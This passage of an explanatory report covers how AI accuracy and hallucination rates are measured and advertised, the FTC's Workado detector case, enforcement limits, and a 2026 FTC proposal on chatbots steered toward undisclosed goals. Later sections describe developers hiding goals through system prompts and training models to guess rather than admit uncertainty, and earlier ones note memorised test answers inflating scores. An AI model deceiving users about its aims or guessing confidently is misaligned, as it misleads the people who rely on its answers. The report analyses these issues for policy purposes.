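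Whether a study counts answers or individual statements can make an even larger difference. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that researchers had assembled from two search methods and four language models, using questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. The researchers split each answer into separate factual claims and checked whether the evidence supported them.

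On the data protection questions, 1.5 percent of the claims made by one system based on GPT-5 were unsupported or contradicted by the evidence. But its answers contained about 18 claims on average, and 20.1 percent of the answers included at least one such claim. Counting only contradicted claims lowered the rates to 0.9 percent of claims and 10.7 percent of answers. A seller could therefore describe the same answers as 99.1 percent accurate, while a critic could say that one answer in five contained a hallucination.

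An accuracy rate can be counted correctly per claim or per answer. The rate per claim is useful to someone who checks every sentence anyway and wants to know how much they will have to correct. The rate per answer is more useful to someone who acts on the whole answer, because one wrong deadline can lose a case even if the answer's other 17 claims are right. An advertisement that gives only the rate per claim is likely to mislead buyers who rely on whole answers, unless it explains the unit.

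Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses yet another denominator for its "hallucination rate". It looks only at the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and counts how often the model guessed wrong instead of admitting that it didn't know. The rate measures a model's willingness to guess, and it can rank models differently from a simple count of wrong answers. Two invented models that each answer 1,000 questions illustrate this:

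| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 60 | 40 | 6% | 60% |
| Model B | 500 | 100 | 400 | 10% | 20% |

Model B has a much lower hallucination rate by this definition, although it gives more wrong answers. A company that advertised B as "three times less likely to hallucinate" would be using a real result to make a misleading claim. A buyer who reads that A has a hallucination rate of 60 percent may also be misled into thinking that most of its answers are false, when 94 percent are correct.

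### Test cases that differ from customers' cases

A company can count errors fairly and still test its product on the wrong cases. The FTC's dispute with Workado over its "98 percent" detector concerned the difference between the text the company had tested it on and the text customers wanted to check.

The mix of questions can change a score considerably. In the Vals AI test, average scores were 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. Only 14 of the 200 questions were of that type, so the overall score would be a poor guide for a firm that mostly handles cross-border disputes. Das and colleagues found that their systems generally hallucinated less on questions written from a legal expert's perspective than from that of a civil officer or an ordinary citizen. A company that tests its product on lawyers' questions and then sells it to the public may therefore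 overstate how well it will work.

Outside researchers can only estimate which questions customers ask. The seller can sample those questions from its own records, if its privacy commitments allow, so it is in the best position to run a representative test. It therefore has less excuse for basing an accuracy figure on easy cases.

Some test questions may also have been in the model's training data, because developers train language models on text from the internet, which often includes published tests and their answers. A model that has memorized the answers may do much worse on new questions of the same difficulty. Magesh and colleagues note that researchers can test commercial products only by sending their questions to the company, which could then fix the errors those questions reveal without fixing the cause. A company can guard against both problems by writing new questions for each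 test and keeping them from the people who develop the product. Vals AI did not show its questions to any of the companies it tested.

Finally, the product may have changed since the test. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing while they tested it in March and April 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version soon afterwards. An update may well improve a product, but the company needs a new test to know that, because a change that improves most answers can make some kinds worse. Critics also can't use the 2024 results as evidence about the products LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell today.

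The same version of a product can also give different answers to the same question, so Vals AI submitted each question at least three times. A company that runs its test several times and advertises the best result overstates the product's accuracy, even if the test is otherwise sound.

### The model's score and the user's result

All the tests described so far measure how the software responds to a tester's well-formed questions. But customers often care about whether they will reach the right answer with the software's help.

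A language model can be much more accurate when tested alone than when people use it. Bean and colleagues (2026, *Nature Medicine*) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. When given the cases directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of them, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, notes that these users did no better than people who relied on their ordinary resources. It concludes that the gap can come from the interaction between person and model as well as from the model's own errors.

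A person describing symptoms to a model may leave one out because it seems unimportant, or may pick the wrong condition from several the model suggests. A test that supplies the full case description and grades only the model's output can't detect either problem.

The 94.9 percent figure would support the claim that the models identified relevant conditions in that share of written test cases. It would not support an app's claim to let you "find out what's wrong with you, with 95 percent accuracy", because a reasonable consumer would take that to mean their own chances of finding out. To make that claim, the company would need to test the app on people like its customers, and ideally compare them with a group that didn't use it. A newer model might narrow the gap, but a higher score for the model alone would not show that it had.

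The gap may also be smaller for trained users. A doctor knows which symptoms to mention and may recognize a bad suggestion, so a product sold only to doctors could perform much better in practice than one sold to patients. But the doctors' product could still perform worse than its score suggests if they reject correct suggestions. A test of the software alone may be enough for products whose output is the final result, such as a scanner that sorts images without human input.

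## The Workado case and what enforcement costs

The case against Workado is the FTC's most direct challenge to a numerical accuracy claim for an AI product. The Arizona company, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold software for writing marketing copy. Its AI Content Detector colored each sentence of a text red, orange or green according to how likely it was to be AI-written. Anyone could use a limited version for free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 Workado sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

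According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised until June 2024 that the detector was 98 percent accurate, or in some places 98.3 percent, at telling human writing from the output of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. In one advertisement, a few lines below the accuracy figure, Workado presented false positives as a selling point, saying the tool "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

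### A model trained on research abstracts

Workado built its detector on a model that two computer science students in Norway had made for their bachelor's thesis and posted on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. Sivesind and Winje reported in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that they had trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On other abstracts, the model was right 98.2 percent of the time and caught 99.7 percent of those that ChatGPT had written.

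The students labeled these scores "in-domain", meaning that the test texts were the same kind as the training texts. They had also trained a detector on a mixture of abstracts and Wikipedia introductions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.997 for Wikipedia introductions but only 0.829 for abstracts. A detector's score can therefore differ sharply between two kinds of text, even if it was trained on both.

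Workado sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text, which the model had not been trained on. The FTC alleged that the company ran no tests on such text and took its figure from the students' results for academic writing. The students' published results also covered non-academic text, so Workado could have learned from them that its claim was wrong. The best accuracy they reported on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5 percent, and the model identified only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts.

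The test differed from the product in two other ways. ChatGPT had produced all the AI-written text in the training data, but Workado also promised to detect the output of other models. The FTC raised this difference but not the second, which was that Workado's tool colored individual sentences, whereas the students' 98.2 percent was for whole abstracts. A single sentence gives a detector much less text to judge, so even a customer who checked only research abstracts had no good reason to expect 98 percent of the colors to be right.

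The FTC brought a single charge, that the 98 percent claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated" when Workado made it. Under that wording, the agency could win by proving either ground. The FTC also described the claim about blog posts and Wikipedia as untrue but did not charge it separately.

### Was the detector no better than a coin toss?

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, most of the attention went to a figure of 53 percent, which the FTC, citing the complaint, called the detector's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" in its press release. Chris Mufarrige, director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss".

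According to the complaint, the model caught 53.2 percent of AI-written, non-academic texts, which is its recall. Accuracy also depends on how often the model correctly cleared human writing. Suppose it wrongly flagged 5 percent of human-written texts. In a test on 1,000 texts of each kind, it would catch 532 of the AI-written texts and clear 950 of the human ones, so it would be right on 1,482 of 2,000, or about 74 percent.

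This is very close to the 74.5 percent accuracy in the complaint. If both of the complaint's figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the false-positive rate must have been about 4 percent. The complaint doesn't state that rate, and it describes 74.5 percent as the students' best result, so the two figures could come from different tests. On the assumption that they belong together, the model compares with a coin as follows:

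| Result for 100 AI-written and 100 human-written texts | Coin toss | Workado's model (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written texts flagged | 50 | 53 |
| Human-written texts flagged | 50 | 4 |
| Correct overall | 100 of 200 (50%) | 149 of 200 (74.5%) |
| Flagged texts that an AI wrote | 50% | 93% |
| Cleared texts that a person wrote | 50% | 67% |

The comparison with a coin toss is fair for a marketer who submitted only AI-written text, because the detector would have given the wrong answer 47 times in 100. Workado told marketers they could use the detector to check whether their AI-written drafts would pass as human. The complaint makes the comparison for these users, but the press release applies it to the whole product.

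For an editor deciding whether to accept a freelancer's article, a flag from the detector was much better evidence than a coin toss, but still weak grounds for an accusation. The FTC warned that a detector's mistakes could lead to a student being wrongly accused of cheating, but recall doesn't measure that risk. A detector that catches 53 percent of AI-written essays could flag no honest students or half of them.

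The error doesn't change the outcome of the case, since 74.5 percent is also far below 98. But anyone who quotes the "53 percent accurate" figure understates what the model could do. The FTC would have good reason to object if a seller advertised a high recall as accuracy.

### What the order requires

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In August 2025, the FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 3–0 to make the settlement final after a 30-day comment period. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 21 lets Workado keep selling its detector but restricts what the company can claim about it and about any other product for detecting AI-generated content.

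Workado must have competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim about a product's effectiveness. The evidence must also be timely, so a 2023 test might stop supporting an advertisement once people have moved on to newer chatbots. Workado does not have to update its software if it stops making the claim, or if it claims only what its existing tests still support, such as a detection rate for text from a particular older model. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, interpreted the order too broadly, as requiring Workado to repeat its tests for every public claim and update its software to keep pace with new models.

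The rules on records are unusually specific about machine learning. For any test it relies on, Workado must keep:

- the test data and its sources, including how many items of each kind it contained
- the testing protocol and the reasons for choosing its methods and measures
- a record of what it did to keep the training data out of the test data
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suited the product's expected uses
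- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices (tables of true and false positives and negatives)

These records would have exposed the problem with the 98 percent claim. Workado would have struggled to justify in writing why it tested a tool for marketing copy on research abstracts. A confusion matrix would also have shown the false-positive rate, which otherwise has to be guessed. The company must also keep evidence that contradicts a claim, including customer complaints, for five years after it last makes the claim.

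Within 180 days of the order, Workado had to send an email written by the FTC to everyone it could identify who had subscribed to its detection products. The email tells customers that Workado claimed 98 percent accuracy, that the FTC found it had no proof, and that it has stopped making the claim. It omits the 74.5 and 53.2 percent figures, so a subscriber who had relied on the detector would not learn how often it was likely to have been wrong. It offers no refund and mildly recommends the product: "it's our hope that you'll use the tool as a guide".

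Workado stopped running the advertisements in June 2024 and selling the subscription that August, but it had until February 2026 to email a notice to existing subscribers. People who had used only the free version were not entitled to one.

The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the government sues Workado for violating it. The company has to send the FTC a sworn compliance report after one year and annually for three years after that. FTC staff may also pose as customers to check its compliance. Workado paid nothing, but each future violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, which is more than it would earn from 1,000 monthly subscription payments.

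### The public statement that disappeared

*Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's summary of the settlement, appeared in the Federal Register on May 2 and describes a duty that the order does not contain. The third of the nine provisions it lists would require Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim about a detector's efficacy.

The final order has eight provisions and omits this one. Its definitions still mention a "Provision titled Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", although no provision has that title. The same reference appears in the April version of the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which also has eight provisions. The FTC must therefore have removed the duty before it asked the public for comments. The summary most likely described an earlier draft, but the agency has not explained the difference.

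Two groups commented on the settlement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, supported it but considered it too weak. EPIC (2025) asked the FTC to make Workado submit its algorithms to independent testing, since an average customer cannot check an accuracy figure, and to declare the company's conduct unfair as well as deceptive. EPIC did not mention a public statement. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another advocacy group, also asked for independent testing. It wanted Workado to publish on its website how well its detection tools work and to tell customers that they could cancel.

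The FTC rejected all of these requests. In reply letters attached to the final order, it argued that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were enough, and that Workado's evidence could include independent tests if the company chose to commission them. Without the requested website disclosure, Workado has no duty to publish its evidence, and only the FTC can demand to see it under the final order. A public statement could have allowed a customer or a rival to spot another test on the wrong kind of text.

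### Why a first violation costs so little

Congress gave the FTC several ways to enforce the ban on deceptive practices, but few let it obtain money for a company's first violation. In an ordinary administrative case, the agency can only order the company to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC can then seek money for customers under Section 19 of the FTC Act by bringing a second case in federal court within three years of the violation. It must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

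This test is much harder to meet than lack of substantiation. A company that misunderstood a test report and advertised an unsupported figure has broken the law, but it may not have been dishonest. The FTC might have had a reasonable case against Workado, because the disappointing results were public and the company advertised training data that the model had never used. But the agency would still have needed years of litigation to recover subscriptions of at most $588 each.

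For decades the FTC avoided this two-step process by going directly to federal court under Section 13(b), which allows it to ask for an injunction. Courts interpreted the power broadly and also ordered companies to repay customers or give up their profits. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). A lower court had ordered Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion in the case, in which the FTC alleged that his payday lending companies had deceived borrowers. The Supreme Court held that an injunction governs future conduct and that Congress would not have attached strict conditions to monetary relief in Section 19 if Section 13(b) already provided it without any.

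A more recent ruling threatens the administrative route as well. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, held that the FTC could not have one of its own administrative judges decide a deceptive advertising claim. The court threw out an order against Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, over advertisements for a "free" product. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) points to important consequences for the FTC's ability to obtain money. A Section 19 claim over deceptive advertising normally starts with an administrative order. Without one, the FTC can still ask a court to stop the advertisements, but it may have no way to obtain money from the company.

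The ruling does not obviously affect settlements such as Workado's, because the company agreed to the order. It could affect future negotiations, since a company that knows the FTC would struggle to win money in court has less reason to offer any.

Regulators can still obtain money from a first offender in some ways. A company can agree to pay, as DoNotPay and accessiBe did. The FTC can also seek money if a company has broken one of its more specific trade rules. The Telemarketing Sales Rule, for example, covers false statements about a product's performance, so a seller who invents an accuracy figure on a sales call may have to pay more than one who puts the same figure on a website. These limits apply only to the FTC, and many state consumer laws allow penalties for a first violation. But a state may choose not to use that power, as when Texas took no money from Pieces Technologies.

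### Judgments and payments

The FTC can also collect much less than it announces. In August 2025 the FTC (2025) sued Air AI, which sold business coaching and licenses connected with its AI products. The agency alleged that some customers, many of them small business owners, had lost as much as $250,000. Air AI settled in March 2026 for an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended nearly all of it because the company and its owners could not pay. They owed $50,000, a fifth of the largest alleged individual loss. The suspension depends on their sworn financial disclosures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026).

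Cox Media Group was better able to pay a settlement over its "Active Listening" advertisements. Under the settlement the FTC announced in May 2026, Cox had to pay $880,000 and its two partners, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, $25,000 each. The money is meant for Cox's customers. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the companies' lawyers already held the money in escrow when the orders became final in August, and that the companies had eight days to hand it over. If any of the three failed to pay, it could not escape the debt through bankruptcy.

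The table compares these cases with others in which the main issue was how well the product worked.

| Company | What the main claims concerned | Judgment or agreed sum | Amount payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Accuracy of an AI-text detector | None | None |
| Pieces Technologies (Texas) | Error rate of hospital summaries | None | None |
| DoNotPay | Legal work as good as a lawyer's | $193,000 | $193,000 |
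| accessiBe | Websites meeting accessibility standards | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | Use of voice data that did not exist | $930,000 | $930,000 |
| Air AI | Earnings and refunds | $18 million | $50,000 |

The two cases about a numerical accuracy or error rate brought in no money. Six settlements are too few to establish a pattern, and the companies differed greatly in size. Earnings cases could plausibly produce larger judgments, though, because a buyer who paid tens of thousands of dollars for a promised income has a loss that is easy to calculate, and the FTC's Business Opportunity Rule specifically covers such promises. A customer of an inaccurate detector may have lost $49 a month, or may have lost a client without finding out why.

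Earnings claims also outnumbered accuracy claims in Operation AI Comply. FTC staff called its three business opportunity cases "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The case against Air AI was similar, although the FTC also accused the company of misstating how well its services performed.

### The AI Action Plan and the end of the Rytr order

Federal policy on AI changed while the Workado case was in progress. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, between the proposed and final orders. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the plan directed the FTC to reconsider its existing orders and also to review investigations begun under earlier administrations to make sure those investigations did not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

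Workado's order became final a month later. On December 22, 2025, the FTC used the plan to cancel an order for the first time, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. That order, issued in 2024, had banned Rytr from offering any service for generating customer reviews.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejects both legal theories behind the original case. One was that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people. The FTC now argued that this theory applies when a company supplies deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or should know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The 2024 complaint had shown that some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any deception. The agency argued that the original case's logic would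 also make pencil and printer manufacturers liable for false advertisements.

The other theory was that the review service was unfair. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC found no evidence of likely injury in the complaint and considered help with drafting an honest review a real benefit.

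The FTC rejected both theories before it concluded that the order burdened innovation. Since Rytr had not broken the law, the order protected nobody, and any burden it imposed was unjustified. This reasoning offers little help to a company that did make an unsupported claim. The FTC also said it would continue to act against companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", and cited its order against DoNotPay as an example.

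All three commissioners in office in 2025 voted for the Workado settlement, and the two who remained in 2026 voted for the Air AI and Cox settlements.

### The argument that enforcement is too weak

EPIC wants stronger orders partly because customers can't inspect an algorithm and have to rely on what the seller tells them. It argues that exaggeration is widespread, and one of its examples is an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The maker advertised 76 to 83 percent accuracy. In a later study of 27,000 patients, accuracy was about 63 percent, and the algorithm missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. EPIC thinks a company that has already published a false figure should not be the only one to check the next figure.

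This argument is stronger because Workado did not have to give up any revenue. Suppose a false accuracy claim earns a company an extra $500,000 and the FTC catches one in ten companies that make such claims. Even if every company caught had to give up the whole $500,000, making the claim would cost an average of only $50,000. The payment would have to reach $5 million before the claim stopped being profitable on average. Companies also have to consider legal fees and bad publicity, but a small company selling cheap subscriptions online may expect few customers to read FTC press releases.

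Larger penalties would not solve the whole problem. Air AI's owners could not have paid $18 million however the law was written, so an early injunction against a company like theirs may protect more people than a large judgment. Penalties also work better if they reflect the harm. Workado's subscribers paid little each, and a multimillion-dollar fine would have been hard to justify without evidence that its mistakes had lowered people's grades or lost them jobs.

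The cost of independent testing is easier to justify, at least for companies that have already misled buyers. The records Workado must keep are useful only if someone reads them, and the FTC has few staff to check the statistics of a company it has already dealt with. Publishing the evidence, as the missing provision would have required, would have been cheaper still, and competitors would have had an obvious reason to examine it.

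### The argument that enforcement burdens innovation

The opposing argument is that AI companies are often small, their products change quickly, and legal duties designed for established industries can stop them from growing. Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, warned in his dissent in the Rytr case that aggressive enforcement risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". His dissent was about banning a tool, but some of the concern also applies to accuracy claims. Twenty years is a long time in this industry, and a start-up may have to keep detailed records about a product it stopped selling long ago. Companies must also guess how large a test the FTC would accept as "competent and reliable evidence".

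Complying would have taken Workado little work. If its detector was about 75 percent accurate on marketing copy, a test on 200 texts would probably have shown accuracy between 69 and 81 percent. That range is wide, but it would have easily ruled out 98 percent. One employee could have collected the texts in a few days, half from writers the company knew and half from chatbots. Workado would have needed a much larger test only to support a claim of an extremely low error rate.

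False claims can also hold back innovation. Mufarrige argued that they make it harder for honest sellers of AI products to reach customers. A competitor that had tested its detector properly and advertised 85 percent accuracy would have looked worse than Workado, even though its product was better. If buyers cannot tell which figures are true, companies gain little from improving their products.

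A more serious drawback is that companies may respond by publishing no accuracy figures. Workado's order applies only if the company makes a claim about effectiveness, so it can comply by making no such claim, and a competitor that reads the order may decide that a vague slogan is safer than an accurate figure of 75 percent. Buyers would then lose some true figures along with the false ones. The FTC can reduce this effect by accepting modest tests for modest claims, as its substantiation policy allows. But the duty to hold evidence gives a company no reason to measure accuracy that it never intends to mention.

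## The 2026 proposal to treat accuracy as an implied promise

In the cases described so far, the seller had made a claim about how well its product worked. Developers of general-purpose chatbots often advertise without one. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat these developers as implicitly promising that the system tries to give users the best answer it can. A developer that secretly built its chatbot to pursue some other goal would probably be deceiving its users, even if it had never published an accuracy figure.

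### An instruction from the president

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on a national policy framework for AI. It directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts, or overrides, "State laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), a civil rights group, points out in its comment on the proposal that the order left the FTC no discretion. The order was based on the assumption that such laws exist and that federal law overrides at least some of them.

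Both FTC commissioners voted to seek comments on the draft. In the FTC's announcement, Ferguson said the responses would help the agency write a policy that advanced Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, and the comment period closed on July 31. The last step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) is the processing of those comments. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

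According to the law firm BCLP, a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Even a final version would create no new offense, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. But companies use such statements to judge whom the agency might investigate, and some would probably change their products to avoid an investigation.

### From a slogan to a violation

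The most careful analysis of the proposal comes from a former FTC official who supports parts of it. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, compares each step with the agency's own 1983 statement on deception. Sayyed ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021. The FTC's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI companies tell the public that their products try to give the best answer that current technology and the available resources allow. As evidence, the FTC quotes marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including the lines "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket".
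2. Users therefore reasonably expect answers that serve their own goals. The FTC cites a figure that consumers accept AI answers without fact-checking more than 90 percent of the time.
3. A developer that steers its system toward a goal users neither set nor expect is likely to mislead them.
4. The hidden goal matters to users' choices, so the deception is material.
5. The developer's motive is no defense, even if it was trying to comply with a state law.

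Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a tax cut raised employment, and the developer has told the model to leave out studies that favor one party's position. Even if every sentence of the answer were true, the user would be wrong about what the system was designed to do, and the FTC would call that deception.

Proving that a developer had steered its chatbot would take different evidence from earlier cases. To challenge Workado's 98 percent claim, the FTC only had to compare it with test results. In a steering case, the agency would want the training guidelines and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Companies often keep these private, so an outsider would usually see only a pattern of odd answers.

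### Wrong answers and steered answers

The FTC distinguishes, in a footnote, steering by design from hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology, so it does not propose to treat every false answer as deception. Sayyed calls this a sensible limit and wants the FTC to expand it. The FTC also acknowledges that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy".

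A developer therefore does not breach Section 5 merely because its chatbot invents a court case. This does not protect a developer that misstates how often such errors occur. Advertising that fewer than one answer in 1,000 contains a hallucination, for example, would be an ordinary accuracy claim, and the FTC reaffirms in the proposal that a developer needs evidence before making one.

Some errors don't fit neatly into either category. A developer may train a model to guess when it lacks the information to answer, because users prefer a confident answer to "I'm not sure". The resulting false answers come partly from a technical limit, the missing information, and partly from the developer's decision about how the model should behave. Users who expect the system to be designed to give true answers might reasonably want to know about that decision. It also probably affects far more answers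 than any political instruction would.

### What a disclosure would have to say

According to the FTC text reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a developer could avoid liability by making clear to users that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". The usual disclaimer that "AI can make mistakes" would probably not be enough, since it warns about errors without mentioning any competing goal.

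The disclosure would also have to be prominent, so a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the hidden goal departs from what users expect, the more "persistent and prominent" the notice would have to be. In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) object that the FTC specifies no wording, format or threshold, so a developer can't know in advance whether its notice is good enough.

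Keith Fentonmiller's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026) applies the test to Truthly, a chatbot that advertises its Catholic worldview and promises to tell users "the truth". It suggests that consumers might struggle to reconcile the two messages, and that Truthly could then face a false advertising charge for giving religious answers. Such a charge seems unlikely, because the FTC judges a claim from the perspective of the group it targets, and people who choose a Catholic chatbot presumably expect Catholic answers. The risk is more troubling for a general chatbot whose users disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

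The proposal would exempt some kinds of steering from disclosure. The FTC assumes that users don't expect a chatbot to produce content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, and it also exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed considers these exemptions reasonable as policy but finds no basis for them in deception law. When a chatbot refuses a request on safety grounds, the user also doesn't get what they asked for. The FTC's examples of improper steering, however, all concern goals such as "equity" or correcting "historical injustices". Sayyed argues that the agency should either apply the same rule to every undisclosed goal or produce evidence that users expect some and not others.

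### Colorado's law and preemption

The FTC's main example of a state law that causes steering is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". But Colorado had already repealed the rules at the center of the dispute, which banned "algorithmic discrimination", according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

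The replacement act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that it covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. Developers must document their tools, and deployers must notify the people affected. If someone sues over discrimination under existing law, the act helps determine each company's share of the fault. None of these duties obviously requires a tool to give a false answer.

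The FTC reasons that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides it. Sayyed shows that this argument fails on the proposal's own terms, because if an adequate disclosure prevents deception, a company can satisfy both laws by altering its system as the state demands and telling users that it has done so. The argument then supports only the much narrower point that obeying a state law doesn't excuse a misleading advertisement, which the digital rights groups also accept.

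Some critics share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws. In its comment, the R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, calls for Congress to set a national framework and objects to using Section 5 for "algorithmic speech-policing". It cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, most of them in the states, and warns that the strictest large state could set the rules for everyone.

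### Did the companies make this promise?

The first step of the argument requires the FTC to read an implied claim into advertising. Under its precedents, the FTC can do this without consumer evidence only when the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Sayyed doubts that "Like an expert in your pocket" meets this standard, and would class much of the quoted marketing as puffery.

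The FTC also derives one promise for the whole industry from several companies' marketing. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that xAI sells its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Anthropic lists accuracy as one aim among several, so it would be odd to hold it to xAI's slogan.

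The evidence about users is weaker still. People who don't check an answer may trust the developer's goals, or they may not care enough about the question to look it up. The figure is also unclear. Sayyed cites a *Forbes* article for it, and the headline gives 91 percent as the share of users who do not fact-check AI, not the share of answers that go unchecked.

The critics' surveys are also inconclusive. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law cites YouGov polling in which most Americans used AI but did not trust it, though people may distrust a chatbot because it makes mistakes, without suspecting a hidden agenda. The ACLU (2026) argues that consumers may well expect AI tools to obey discrimination law, and cites a survey in which 91 percent of British adults thought AI should treat people fairly. That survey measured what people want from AI, which may differ from what they expect.

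The FTC could measure expectations directly by showing one group of people a developer's advertisements and another group an unrelated advertisement, then asking both what the chatbot does when accuracy conflicts with safety or fairness. If the first group was much more likely to say that accuracy always takes priority, the advertisements probably conveyed the promise. The agency has relied on consumer surveys before, including in a case against ECM BioFilms, a maker of plastics additives, where an appeals court upheld its decision in 2017.

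Several critics also complain that the FTC has identified nobody who was deceived. Techdirt's article says the proposal names no false advertisement either, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law found no documented case of a user misled because a developer had tried to follow a state AI law or civil rights protections. The lack of an identified victim would be no defense in an actual case, but it is a better objection to a general policy, which has no particular advertisement or product to examine. Sayyed reports that the FTC's main evidence of developers distorting facts is one Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The agency could have investigated whether the problem exists by using its power to demand information from companies.

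### Accuracy compared with what?

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reject the idea, implied by talk of "suppressing" accuracy, that a model would be more accurate if its developer left it alone. They say no neutral version of a model exists. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which doesn't make it truthful or even very useful. They then adjust its behavior, often using people's ratings of its answers, and every choice about what to reward reflects somebody's judgment. The law firm ZwillGen makes a similar criticism in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

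This is a good reason not to use the untouched model as a standard, but steering may still be detectable. Many questions have correct answers, and an investigator with access could ask the same model those questions with and without a suspect instruction. If the instruction made the answers worse, the company would need to explain why it was there. Steering through the choice of training data would be much harder to isolate, because the investigator would need a second model trained without that data.

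Civil rights groups make a different objection, that correcting bias can make a system more accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says bias is a source of wrong outputs because developers train their systems on data shaped by past discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center also rejects the idea that addressing bias makes a system less accurate in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, a behavior unrelated to their qualifications.

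Whether a correction helps depends on what caused the difference between groups. For example, a hypothetical tool decides on 100 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 80 applicants would repay, and in group B, 60 would.

| Version of the tool | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks some of group B's payment records, so it rejects 20 people who would repay | 80 | 40 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
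| Has the missing records | 80 | 60 | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Must approve the same number in each group | 70 | 70 | 180 of 200 (90%) |

Adding the missing records reduces the gap between the groups and removes every error. Requiring equal approvals closes the gap, but the tool then rejects ten people in group A who would repay and approves ten in group B who would not. The FTC's theory fits the equal-approval rule, while the civil rights organizations are mostly describing missing or distorted data. A lender may not know which situation it is in, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

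The objection therefore refutes any general claim that fairness rules make AI less accurate. Some rules might still do so, but the FTC would have to show that a particular law makes a particular tool less accurate.

### Free speech

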